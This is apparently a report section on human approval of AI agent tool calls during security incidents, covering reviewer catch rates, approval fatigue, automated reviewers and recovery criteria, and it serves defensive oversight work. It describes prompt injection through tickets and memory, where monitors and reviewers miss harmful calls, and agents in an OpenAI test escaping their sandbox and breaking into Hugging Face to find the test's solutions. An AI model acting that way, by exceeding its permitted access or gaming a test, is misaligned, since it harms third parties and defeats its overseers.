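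Staged attacks wouldn't capture everything that happens in a real company, so organisations would also have to publish records from actual incidents. Useful records would include the logging settings at the time of the alert, when the response began, every proposed call and the decision on it, and facts that emerged later from other sources, such as a mail provider's logs. If investigators working from confirmed runs identified more of the attack than those working from a snapshot and a simulated copy, that would be a good reason to keep the agent running. Otherwise, the operator would need to justify keeping it in service by the work it does for customers.

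## How well people catch harmful calls when they must approve all of them

In recent experiments, people approved between 24% and 86% of the harmful requests they were shown. Review is a real safeguard at the low end of that range, but at the high end it stops only about one harmful request in seven.

### What the experiments found

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the closest test of per-call confirmation. Yan recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse all 18 of the assistant's actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The assistant overreached without any attacker involved.

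*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) did include attacks. Eighty volunteers each used one of four approval screens to make 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but hidden instructions lead it to copy raw invoice rows into the report. The request to send the report uses a permitted tool and an approved recipient, so it looks fine unless the reviewer knows what went into the file.

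The often-repeated figure that people miss a third of risky commands comes from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About a third of the commands are threats. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, analyses more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

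| Study | Harmful share of requests | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yan, 34 people approving everything | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt, 20 people | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, clearest screen, 20 people | 50% | 75.8% | 14.2% |
| scalex.dev, over 40,000 plays | About 34% | 66.3% | No overall figure |
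| Anthropic, 1,053 people | One request per session | 13.6% | Not reported |

Some misses are less alarming than others. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 people approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. The group approved 66 of the other 204 overreaching requests, or 32%.

In the game, 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Some of the others who caught every threat did so by blocking every command. Forty-five per cent of players refused a routine command that deletes old build files.

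A larger study of compromised agents, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), produced lower figures, but its participants did not approve individual calls. The researchers had 303 people work with hijacked agents on jobs such as choosing between applicants or answering email, then asked them whether anything had seemed unusual. With a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something. This rose to 20% with a reminder beside every response and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work. Technical experts did no better than other participants.

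The most encouraging result comes from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study in which 22 people watched recordings of a web agent using sites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. In 14 of 16 tasks, people overseeing the agent avoided the manipulation at least as often as people working alone. The overseers almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it, but they also concentrated on whatever the agent had selected and overlooked the rest of the page. On the site that hid important information, only a third of them avoided the manipulation.

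Reviewers are poor judges of their own performance, so an operator can't find out how well they are doing just by asking them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, but their success at finding defects varied widely. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often not the ones that would have exposed the defects.

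### Why reviewers stop looking closely

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as they handle more approval requests. In Anthropic's study, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may not be due to fatigue, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Players of the browser game also missed more threats towards the end, though they had little time left by then.

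Harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones in ordinary work. Darinor's *"Ask the User to Approve" Is Not a Security Control* (2026) points out that someone who has seen 40 harmless installation commands is right to expect the next one to be harmless. Security teams have the same trouble with alerts. *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026) cites figures from the security company Vectra that teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and ignore 67% of them.

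Even an attentive reviewer may not understand the request. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. Another 80 involved users who had set the agent to approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

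Players of the browser game missed "npm run analyze" more often than any other command, approving it 65% of the time. It runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze", so the command alone doesn't show what the script does. But the agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, showed that this script sent data to an outside address.

Time pressure encourages approval because a refusal holds up the work. The retailer's reviewer, for example, would have customers waiting for replies. Past approvals can also build trust in the agent, although *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises earlier research in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on, and 17 developers described their oversight as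 spot-checking.

An attacker can also make an approval request itself misleading.

Showing people fewer prompts may not make them examine each one more carefully. Yan asked another group of 35 people to write their own rules about which kinds of action the assistant could take. They mostly chose "ask me", and saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. They approved 67% of the overreaching requests that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. Their rules had already blocked some requests, so the two groups weren't judging quite the same set.

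### How people use approval prompts at work

Anthropic's August 2026 figures show users of Claude Code approving 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%. These rates don't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they evidently don't approve whatever appears on the screen. But developers have more reason to disagree with a plan for how to do the work than with a prompt to run a test.

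By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

Experienced users rely less on individual approvals. An Anthropic study from February 2026, discussed in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, found that full automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions among new users to more than 40% by a user's 750th session. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, reprinted in The Greek Courier, 2026) suggests growing trust as one explanation, but adds that some people may simply be changing a default that never suited them.

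The same users interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. They seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That can work well for code, which a developer can usually restore, but stepping in would come too late to stop the retailer's email.

### Letting a model review the calls

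Anthropic's response to approval fatigue is auto mode, in which a separate model reviews calls in place of the user. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change OpenAI made to Codex, in which a reviewing agent replaces the user's approval for actions outside the sandbox.

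Anthropic's reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then decides whether the user authorised the action. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of earlier calls, which might contain hidden instructions. A fast first check leans towards blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders any call the first one flags. File reads and edits to files inside the project skip this review.

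Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to its 1,053 testers. The testers caught only six of the commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943, raising the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

Auto mode's performance depends heavily on the kind of harm. In the engineering article, it missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, but 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked.

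Anthropic has since strengthened the system. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on artificial attacks that the safety company Apollo Research inserted into real coding sessions. In a separate test of 72 prompt injections, each tried ten times, none succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran with permission checks bypassed, so the models were already resisting nearly all of these attacks. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well auto mode would control an agent that an attacker had taken over.

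The full system refuses fewer harmless calls than its first check alone, but it misses more overreaching actions. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees, while the first check alone would have blocked 8.5%. The first check alone would have missed only 6.6% of the 52 overreaching actions. A team building an automatic check for use during an incident might prefer to use only the first, stricter one.

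Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people can leave it running, so its comparison with human review deserves some caution. But Anthropic also warns users in its engineering article not to replace careful human review with auto mode for critical systems. The 1,053 testers were doing ordinary coding work and nobody had warned them of an attack, so their 13.6% catch rate is a poor guide to what a careful reviewer could achieve.

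### Would reviewers do better during an incident?

An incident reviewer expects trouble, isn't trying to finish a piece of code, and may know from the investigation what to look for. The experiments offer some support for the idea that such a reviewer would do better. When harmful requests were common enough that people could learn to expect them, people caught between 45% and 76% of them, far more than Anthropic's unsuspecting testers did. However, the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and displays, so alertness may not explain the improvement.

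Knowing that agents can be dangerous doesn't seem to be enough to make people review their actions closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. Among those who knew of at least one incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The knowledge probably didn't cause the carelessness, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly. These results may not apply to people who know that the agent they are using has been compromised, which is different from knowing that agents sometimes go wrong.

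Harmful calls may still be rare during an incident. If the retailer's agent makes 2,000 calls a day and five are hostile, 99.75% of the requests are harmless. The reviewer is alert, as the players of the browser game were, but sees a mix of requests more like the one that made Anthropic's testers less attentive. None of these experiments tested alert reviewers when harmful calls were rare.

Showing people more of an agent's actions doesn't necessarily improve their judgement. According to the summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* that the method of oversight affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them. Per-call confirmation guarantees that a reviewer is shown every hostile call, but the reviewer still has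 to recognise it as hostile.

### A weak barrier and a strong alarm

The earlier calculation for a reviewer who catches 95% of harmful calls covered only the chance of a mistake. If a reviewer misses each of k harmful calls with probability m, again independently, then

P(at least one gets through) = 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

P(at least one is caught) = 1 − mᵏ

If a reviewer misses one third of harmful calls and the agent makes five, the chance that the reviewer approves at least one is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%. The chance that the reviewer catches at least one is 1 − (1/3)⁵, or about 99.6%. The reviewer is therefore much more likely to discover that something is wrong than to block every harmful call.

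The 87% figure matters more if each of the five calls does harm by itself, such as by emailing a different customer's details to the attacker. But the theft in the retailer's example needs three calls in a row: a broad search, an export and an email. If the operator stops the agent at the first refusal, the theft succeeds only if the reviewer approves all three.

| Miss rate per call | At least one of five gets through | At least one of five is caught | All three steps of the theft get through |
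| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One third (scalex.dev) | 87% | 99.6% | 3.7% |
| 40.3% (Yan) | 92% | 98.9% | 6.5% |
| 86.4% (Anthropic) | Over 99.9% | 52% | 64.5% |

A reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would be bad at both stopping harmful calls and alerting others to them. The case for confirming every call therefore depends on reviewers doing much better during an incident than people do in routine work.

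False alarms further weaken confirmation as a safeguard. Suppose the reviewer sees 200 harmless calls along with the five harmful ones, refuses 6% of the harmless calls and catches two thirds of the harmful ones. That makes 12 mistaken refusals and about three correct ones. Someone has to examine each refusal before the operator knows whether it was correct, and an operator who stopped the agent at the first refusal would usually be stopping it over a harmless call.

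The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If two thirds of reviewers catch every harmful call of a certain kind and the other third catch none, perhaps because they don't know what one of the arguments means, the average miss rate is still one third. But the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer catches at least one of five calls falls from 99.6% to 67%. The chance that at least one gets through also falls, from 87% to 33%, because two thirds of reviewers stop all five.

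Real reviewers would fall somewhere between these cases. Approving a broad search can make the export that follows seem reasonable, so one miss makes another more likely. Catching a hostile call makes the next one easier to catch, because the reviewer then knows roughly what it will look like. An attacker would do better to repeat a kind of call that has already been approved than to try five different kinds.

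### What might help

Of the ways to help people catch harmful calls, better displays have the most evidence. With an ordinary prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 55% of the harmful requests. Showing the exact arguments reduced that to 43%, and adding the user's original restriction and a log of the agent's earlier actions reduced it to 32.5%. The clearest screen presented the same facts but explained how they were connected, for example by stating that an attachment came from raw invoice rows. Volunteers using it approved 24%.

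Most of that improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of the last step is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the clearest screen cut harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Each group approved seven of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps. For the retailer, the line "this file contains every customer's record" beside the email request would probably help more than the filename.

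A convenient display can make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped participants find errors faster and feel surer of their answers, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that first runs a shell command in an isolated snapshot, so the approval decision can be based on what the command does. This would expose a harmful script with a harmless name, but it can't show what a recipient will do with an email.

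Shorter shifts should help if reviewers pay less attention with each prompt. Anthropic's figures suggest changing reviewers well before the fiftieth prompt. But in the same data, testers early in their sessions still missed 83% of the dangerous commands, so a fresh reviewer probably isn't enough.

Ou notes that some organisations require several people to approve high-risk actions. If two reviewers each miss a third of harmful calls independently, and either can refuse, both will miss only one in nine of them. At the rate in Yan's study, the pair would also refuse about 11% of harmless calls, compared with 6% for a single reviewer. The benefit shrinks when a call is hard for everyone. Two randomly chosen players of the browser game would both approve "npm run analyze" about 42% of the time. Paired reviewers appear not to have been tested on agents' tool calls in any published study, so the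 case for using them on irreversible actions is based on this arithmetic and on practice elsewhere.

An operator could measure how well a reviewer is doing by planting test requests. Darinor recommends inserting clearly bad requests in a test environment, much as companies send staff fake phishing emails. During an incident, the program could mix a few into the real queue, provided it never runs them and labels them in the log so investigators don't mistake them for part of the attack. A few tests give only a rough estimate. If a reviewer misses three of ten, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%. But a reviewer who approves several obvious thefts in a row needs replacing.

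### An experiment with warned reviewers

Researchers could test the missing combination by hiring security or customer-support workers to review a simulated support agent's calls for half a day. They would tell half the reviewers that an attacker had compromised the agent. They would also vary the share of hostile calls from one in 20 to one in 400, and place those calls at random points in the session so that reviewers who clicked quickly didn't distort the measure of fatigue. Some simulated attacks should change tactics after a refusal, as a real one might.

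Other groups would see only the calls that fixed rules or an automatic reviewer had flagged. For each group, the researchers would record whether customer data left the company, how many hostile calls ran before the first correct refusal, and how many harmless calls the reviewers refused. If warned reviewers still caught most hostile calls near the end of the session, even when such calls were rare, confirming every call would work as a safeguard. If they caught few that the automatic reviewer had missed, as in Anthropic's study, the operator would have little reason to make a person confirm every call.

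## What confirmation costs in speed and staff

Even a reviewer who never made a mistake would slow the agent down, because every call waits for someone to read it. Whether an operator can sustain this depends mainly on how many calls each reviewer handles and how long the investigation lasts.

### Calls per minute

The time for one call is the sum of three parts:

time per call = agent time + waiting time + review time

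Agent time is how long the model takes to choose the call and the tool takes to run it. Waiting time lasts from the proposal until a reviewer opens the request, and review time from then until the decision. An agent that makes one call after another completes

calls per minute = 60 ÷ time per call in seconds

An agent that takes 6 seconds per call makes 10 calls a minute without confirmation. If a reviewer is always ready and spends 20 seconds on each call, every call takes 26 seconds and the rate falls to 2.3 calls a minute.

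A reviewer who needs 20 seconds per decision can make three decisions a minute, so if ten agents share that reviewer, each gets at most 0.3 calls a minute. Each call then takes 200 seconds, including 174 in the queue. One reviewer can't serve even two agents without delay, since a single agent takes up 20 of every 26 seconds of the reviewer's time.

Selective approval takes much less time. If one call in ten needs review, the average call takes 6 + 0.1 × 20 = 8 seconds, and a single agent makes 7.5 calls a minute.

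| Arrangement | Calls a minute for each agent | Fall from 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent, one call in ten reviewed | 7.5 | 25% |
| Ten agents, one reviewer, one call in ten reviewed | 3 at most | 70% |
| One agent, every call reviewed | 2.3 | 77% |
| Ten agents, one reviewer, every call reviewed | 0.3 at most | 97% |
| One agent, five-minute wait before every review | 0.18 | 98% |

The last row describes a night when the reviewer is at home and takes five minutes to respond to each request. The support agent's five calls would take 27 minutes, compared with about two minutes during the day. If the reviewer stayed at the screen after the first request, the calls would take about seven minutes. Some approval software would time out before then. The Aegis research system, for example, waits at most five minutes for a decision.

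The 20-second assumption is realistic for a fairly simple screen. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with an ordinary prompt and 23.4 seconds when the screen showed the exact arguments. The screen on which people approved the fewest harmful requests took 33.2 seconds. At that speed, one agent would make about 1.5 calls a minute, reducing the remaining throughput by roughly a third. Throughput depends on the mean decision time, which a few long deliberations can push well above the median.

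The agent's speed matters less than the time a person takes to confirm each call. In tests reported in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.5 took 3.75 seconds per step. Using that figure instead of six seconds raises the rate with human confirmation only from 2.3 calls a minute to 2.5. The automated reviewer in the same tests added 1.57 seconds per step, which would allow about 11 calls a minute.

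### How many people it takes

Suppose the retailer's support agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day. At 20 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 11 hours. One reviewer working eight hours without a break would get through 1,440, so the retailer would need a second shift or would end the day with 560 calls still waiting for confirmation.

Keeping one reviewer on duty day and night takes 168 hours a week, the work of more than four full-time employees before counting holidays. The retailer would also have to rotate reviewers often, because those in Anthropic's study caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. At 2.3 calls a minute, a reviewer would reach the fiftieth prompt after 22 minutes.

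Staff may spend less time doing the work themselves than confirming the agent's calls. If the 2,000 calls serve 200 tickets, each ticket needs ten calls and 200 seconds of review. An employee who can answer a ticket in three minutes would finish sooner without the agent. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), a study participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." Confirmation could still be worthwhile if the live agent gives investigators evidence they can't get elsewhere, or if the reviewers don't have the skills to do the agent's work.

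The retailer would need about 155 hours of review for two weeks of confirmation, or roughly four working weeks for one person. Many companies could manage that by borrowing staff from other teams. Three months of confirmation would require about 1,000 hours.

Figures from coding agents suggest that selective approval saves most of the review time. Trębacz and colleagues describe an internal OpenAI snapshot in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted the user. At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 10,000 would take 56 hours, while reviewing the 720 would take four. When OpenAI's automated reviewer handled those 720, only three ended with the agent stopping to ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues caution that these proportions depend on the work and on how the operator configures the sandbox.

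Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. Teams that adopt a new feature may differ from those that don't, so auto mode may not explain the whole increase. Confirming every call would probably slow work more than this comparison suggests, because ordinary manual approval in Claude Code lets many routine calls run without a prompt.

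### The attacker has to wait too

The same delays slow an attacker working through the agent's tools. Suppose a hijacked support agent steals five records with each search. Without confirmation, it could make 600 searches an hour and collect 3,000 records. Confirming each search would cut that to about 690 records an hour, even if the reviewer approved every search. Investigators would have more time to notice the pattern and stop the agent.

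The delay is much less useful against a short attack. The five-call theft takes 30 seconds without confirmation and 130 seconds with a reviewer who approves every call. Confirmation limits the number of calls, but a single export can contain every customer's record.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 gives an idea of how many actions reviewers might face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in the test escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the test's solutions, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold. These agents were attackers and nobody was approving their calls, so the case differs from that of a service an operator has placed under confirmation.

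In *17,600 Actions* (2026), Docker, which sells isolated environments for agents, uses the incident to argue against relying on human approval. It calculates that reviewing each action for 30 seconds would take 147 hours. At 20 seconds, the total is about 98 hours. The action count comes from Hugging Face, whose interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), gives the exact figure as 17,613 and groups the actions into about 6,280 clusters. Reviewing one request per cluster would take 35 hours at 20 seconds each.

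The agents' recovered actions averaged 2.7 a minute, slightly below the three a minute that one reviewer could handle without resting. Hugging Face's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), dates these actions from 02:28 on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13, a span of just under 108 hours. But the work came in bursts, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 actions for July 11 alone. Those would have needed 43 hours of review, which six people working full eight-hour shifts could have covered.

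A large company could find six people for an emergency, so the total hours alone don't rule out human review. Attention would be a bigger problem. Hugging Face said that most of the actions failed and "went nowhere", according to Fortune (2026), so reviewers would have had to read thousands of unsuccessful probes. But they might not have had to read all 17,600 actions, because a reviewer who recognised an early attack could have had the agent stopped.

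The incident also shows why operators need to respond quickly and correctly. On June 27, OpenAI's monitoring flagged agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that stopping it wasn't necessary. OpenAI detected further suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended.

OpenAI has since set targets for responding to alerts from its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions:

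- The system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces.
- The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.
- If the teams paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity.
- OpenAI is building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page within a short time.

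An agent making 10 calls a minute completes 300 in half an hour, but at most 69 if a person must confirm each one. If nobody is available to approve calls and the software refuses unanswered requests, the agent completes none, so it cannot continue when someone misses a page.

### Approvals that come too late

Slow approvals can also break tasks that depend on timing. Docker notes that short-lived credentials expire during long-running tasks. Suppose the retailer's agent gets a token that lasts 15 minutes for a task of 40 calls. The task normally takes four minutes but takes more than 17 with confirmation, so the token expires before the agent finishes. A longer-lived token would solve this, but anyone who stole it would also have longer to use it.

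A timeout partway through a task can leave customers worse off than if the agent had never started. The agent might order a replacement for a damaged parcel and then propose cancelling the original charge. If nobody approves the second call in time, the customer pays twice. The agent may also propose the call again, adding to the queue that caused the timeout. Reviewers should therefore finish or reverse any task they have partly approved before ending a shift.

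An approval can also become outdated if the facts behind it change before the call runs. Suppose the agent proposes a refund, and an employee issues the same refund by hand while the request is waiting. The reviewer still sees the refund as unpaid and approves a second payment. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Approved Too Late* (2026) separates this problem from poor judgement by testing approvals that were correct when issued.

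Binding an approval to the exact request doesn't solve this, because the request hasn't changed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined how software kits for building agents handle approvals. Two, LangChain's approval component and the OpenHands kit, don't recheck the approval policy or the state of outside systems when the tool runs. OpenHands also runs every pending action once the user confirms.

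One countermeasure in *Mind the Gap* (2025) rewrites the user's request so that the agent checks the current state just before acting. A hijacked agent could ignore that instruction, so during an incident the program should do the check. The retailer's program could save the order's status when the reviewer opens the refund request and read it again just before paying. If the status had changed, the program would ask for a new approval, which would take another 20 seconds.

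### Diverted investigators and workarounds

The people best able to recognise a hostile call are often the ones investigating the attack. If they are approving three calls a minute, they have no time to read logs, trace stolen credentials or find out how the attacker got in. Hugging Face's staff worked around the clock even without an approval queue, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They used AI agents to analyse the attack log in hours instead of the usual days.

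Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. An operator who expects a model to summarise approval requests should test it on hostile examples before an incident, because the same safeguards might stop it from summarising the requests that most need attention.

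Delays also encourage users to avoid the controls. OpenAI, describing an automated code reviewer, warns that people will bypass a system that is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome". Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost any program. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 5% of people who use Claude Code from the command line allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad.

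These figures describe ordinary coding, and there appear to be no comparable figures for a service where a human confirms every tool call. An administrator can lock the agent's approval settings during an incident, but it is harder to stop an impatient employee from pasting a customer's complaint into a personal chatbot account. The operator would then have no record of what the chatbot received or produced. The retailer could reduce the temptation by giving staff an approved way to answer urgent tickets by hand.

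### Approving several calls at once

A reviewer can save time by deciding on several calls together. Suppose the agent proposes five order lookups and the reviewer spends 40 seconds on the whole set. If each lookup also takes six seconds of agent time, the batch takes 70 seconds, a rate of 4.3 calls a minute.

Batching only works for calls whose arguments the agent already knows. The support agent can't propose looking up a customer's order until it has read the ticket. Batching also cuts the reviewer's time on each call from 20 seconds to eight, and the reviewer may miss one hostile lookup among four ordinary ones. The screen should let the reviewer refuse one call without rejecting the rest.

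OpenAI says Codex lets users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Approving a whole type of action saves more time than batching, but the reviewer can no longer check the arguments of later calls. A hijacked support agent could propose an ordinary customer search, get session-wide approval and then search for any customer.

With plan-level approval, the agent lists its intended steps and a person approves the list before any step runs. A plan for a late parcel might be to read the ticket, find the sender's order and reply to the sender. If a ten-call plan takes one minute to review, the agent can complete all ten calls in two minutes, or five a minute. The program has to compare each call with the approved plan and hold any that don't match.

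The reviewer usually can't see the exact arguments in advance, because the order number appears only when the agent opens the ticket. The plan therefore needs enforceable limits, such as allowing searches only for the ticket's sender. If the reviewer approves such a plan before the agent reads the ticket, instructions hidden in the ticket can't add an export to it. But a poisoned memory note could influence the plan from the start.

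An agent may also describe one step and carry out another. In a small preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, this was the most common error. One AI travel agent, with no attacker involved, listed July 4 as the start date but selected July 9.

Zhou and colleagues also studied checking at intervals. When a person finds an error at a checkpoint, they must locate the first wrong step and explain how to correct it, and the agent must then redo that step and those after it. Checking less often saves time on checks but leaves more work to redo after an error. If each step has a probability p of being correct, all k steps since the last check are correct with probability pᵏ. When p is 0.9, that probability falls to 59% after five steps.

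Their model chooses checkpoints based on these probabilities and the time each activity takes. In a test with 48 people, these checkpoints reduced task time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The test didn't compare them with confirming every step. The model also assumes that the agent can redo its mistakes, so it shouldn't be used to choose when to review actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email that can't be retracted.

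Reviewers can save some time, while still deciding on each call, by correcting a bad call instead of refusing it and waiting for another. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that LangChain lets a person edit a call's arguments before approving it. The retailer's reviewer could narrow a search from every customer to the one who wrote in. The log should keep the original arguments, because the broad search may be evidence of the attack.

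### What operators should publish

OpenAI monitors how often calls need review, how often its automated reviewer approves or rejects them, how much delay the review adds and how often users override it, according to Trębacz and colleagues. Those measurements would also be useful for human confirmation, but an operator deciding whether it can afford the measure needs to know the staff time as well. After an incident, operators should publish:

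- the number of agents and reviewers on duty during each shift
- the calls proposed, approved, refused and timed out each hour
- waiting time and review time, reported separately
- staff hours spent on approvals, including those of diverted investigators
- tasks completed, abandoned or left half-finished, compared with a normal week
- approvals that went stale, and any known use of tools outside the approval system

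An operator who measures the time a request waits for a reviewer separately from the time spent reviewing it can tell whether to add reviewers or make the review screen clearer. Claude Code's logs record both as a single permission wait, so an operator using it would also have to record when the reviewer opened each request. The operator could also compare staff hours per completed ticket with the time a ticket takes by hand, to see whether people could have done the work faster themselves.

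Operators should publish the longest waits as well as the average. If 95 calls each take 20 seconds to approve and five each take an hour, the average is more than three minutes, which is far from the actual wait for any call.

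## How the confirmation rules are relaxed after the incident

The burden of reviewing every call grows over time, so an operator has good reason to stop as soon as it safely can. But stopping too early can undo the response. If the retailer returns to its everyday settings while the attacker's note is still in the agent's memory, the agent can repeat the theft in its next session with nobody watching.

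Waiting too long to relax the rules is also a mistake, because reviewers get used to approving and staff find ways around the queue. Anthropic reported that in mid-2026, the share of Claude Code's command-line users who had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Those developers weren't dealing with an attack, but staff would probably make similar exceptions after an incident if nobody deliberately relaxed the strict rules.

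An operator can guard against both mistakes by writing down, on the day confirmation starts, its conditions for ending it. Under NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *RC — Recover*, organisations should declare the end of recovery "based on criteria", which they choose themselves.

### Conditions for letting any call run unreviewed

For the retailer, five conditions seem reasonable.

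1. Investigators have found how the attacker got in and closed that route. For a stolen token, that means cancelling it. After a prompt injection, nobody can promise that the model will resist the next one, so the retailer has to remove the malicious ticket, strip hidden text from new tickets and add fixed rules against the calls the attack needed.
2. The operator has replaced every credential the agent could reach and tested that the old ones no longer work. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises reducing the agent's permissions at the same time.
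3. Staff have cleaned the agent's memory and other stored context. In CoSAI's sample procedure for poisoned memory, they delete or relabel the bad records, and reset the agent if the attack affected how it plans. They also need to check any backup before restoring it, because one made after the attacker arrived may contain the same note.
4. The team has replayed the attack several times, and it has failed each time.
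5. A named owner of the service has signed off. CoSAI wants leadership approval at key stages of recovery. The person running the approval queue shouldn't be the one to sign, having the most to gain from closing it.

The team should replay the attack in an isolated copy of the agent with per-call confirmation switched off, since otherwise the attack might fail only because a reviewer refused a call. The team should also reword the hidden text, in case a new filter recognises only the original wording.

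One failed attempt to repeat the attack is weak evidence that the fix works, because the model's outputs vary. Suppose the attack originally worked in 30% of runs. With no fix, ten attempts in a row would still fail 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). If the attack originally worked in 10% of runs, ten attempts in a row would fail 35% of the time with no fix, and the team would need about 30 failed runs in a row for similar confidence.

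Sometimes investigators cannot find the entry route. The retailer could then rebuild the agent from a copy made before the incident and let only the narrowest reads run without confirmation. It would still require approval for outgoing messages until investigators learned more or the owner accepted the risk in writing.

### Which calls to release first

CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, checking each phase and monitoring more closely than usual. The Isle of Man guidance also recommends re-enabling features gradually, with stronger approvals, filtering and monitoring. Neither specifies the order in which to restore an agent's tools.

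*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) comes closer, with a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. In live systems, the agent can read data and propose changes by itself, a person approves changes before they happen, and the software refuses deletions. The retailer can use the same idea to decide the order in which it stops requiring confirmation for different kinds of tool calls.

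| Stage | Calls that run without approval | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow internal reads | read_ticket and search_customers | Only the record of the customer who sent the ticket |
| Reversible writes | write_memory | A label from a fixed list, which the program deletes after seven days |
| External messages | send_email | A standard reply to the ticket's sender, with no attachment |
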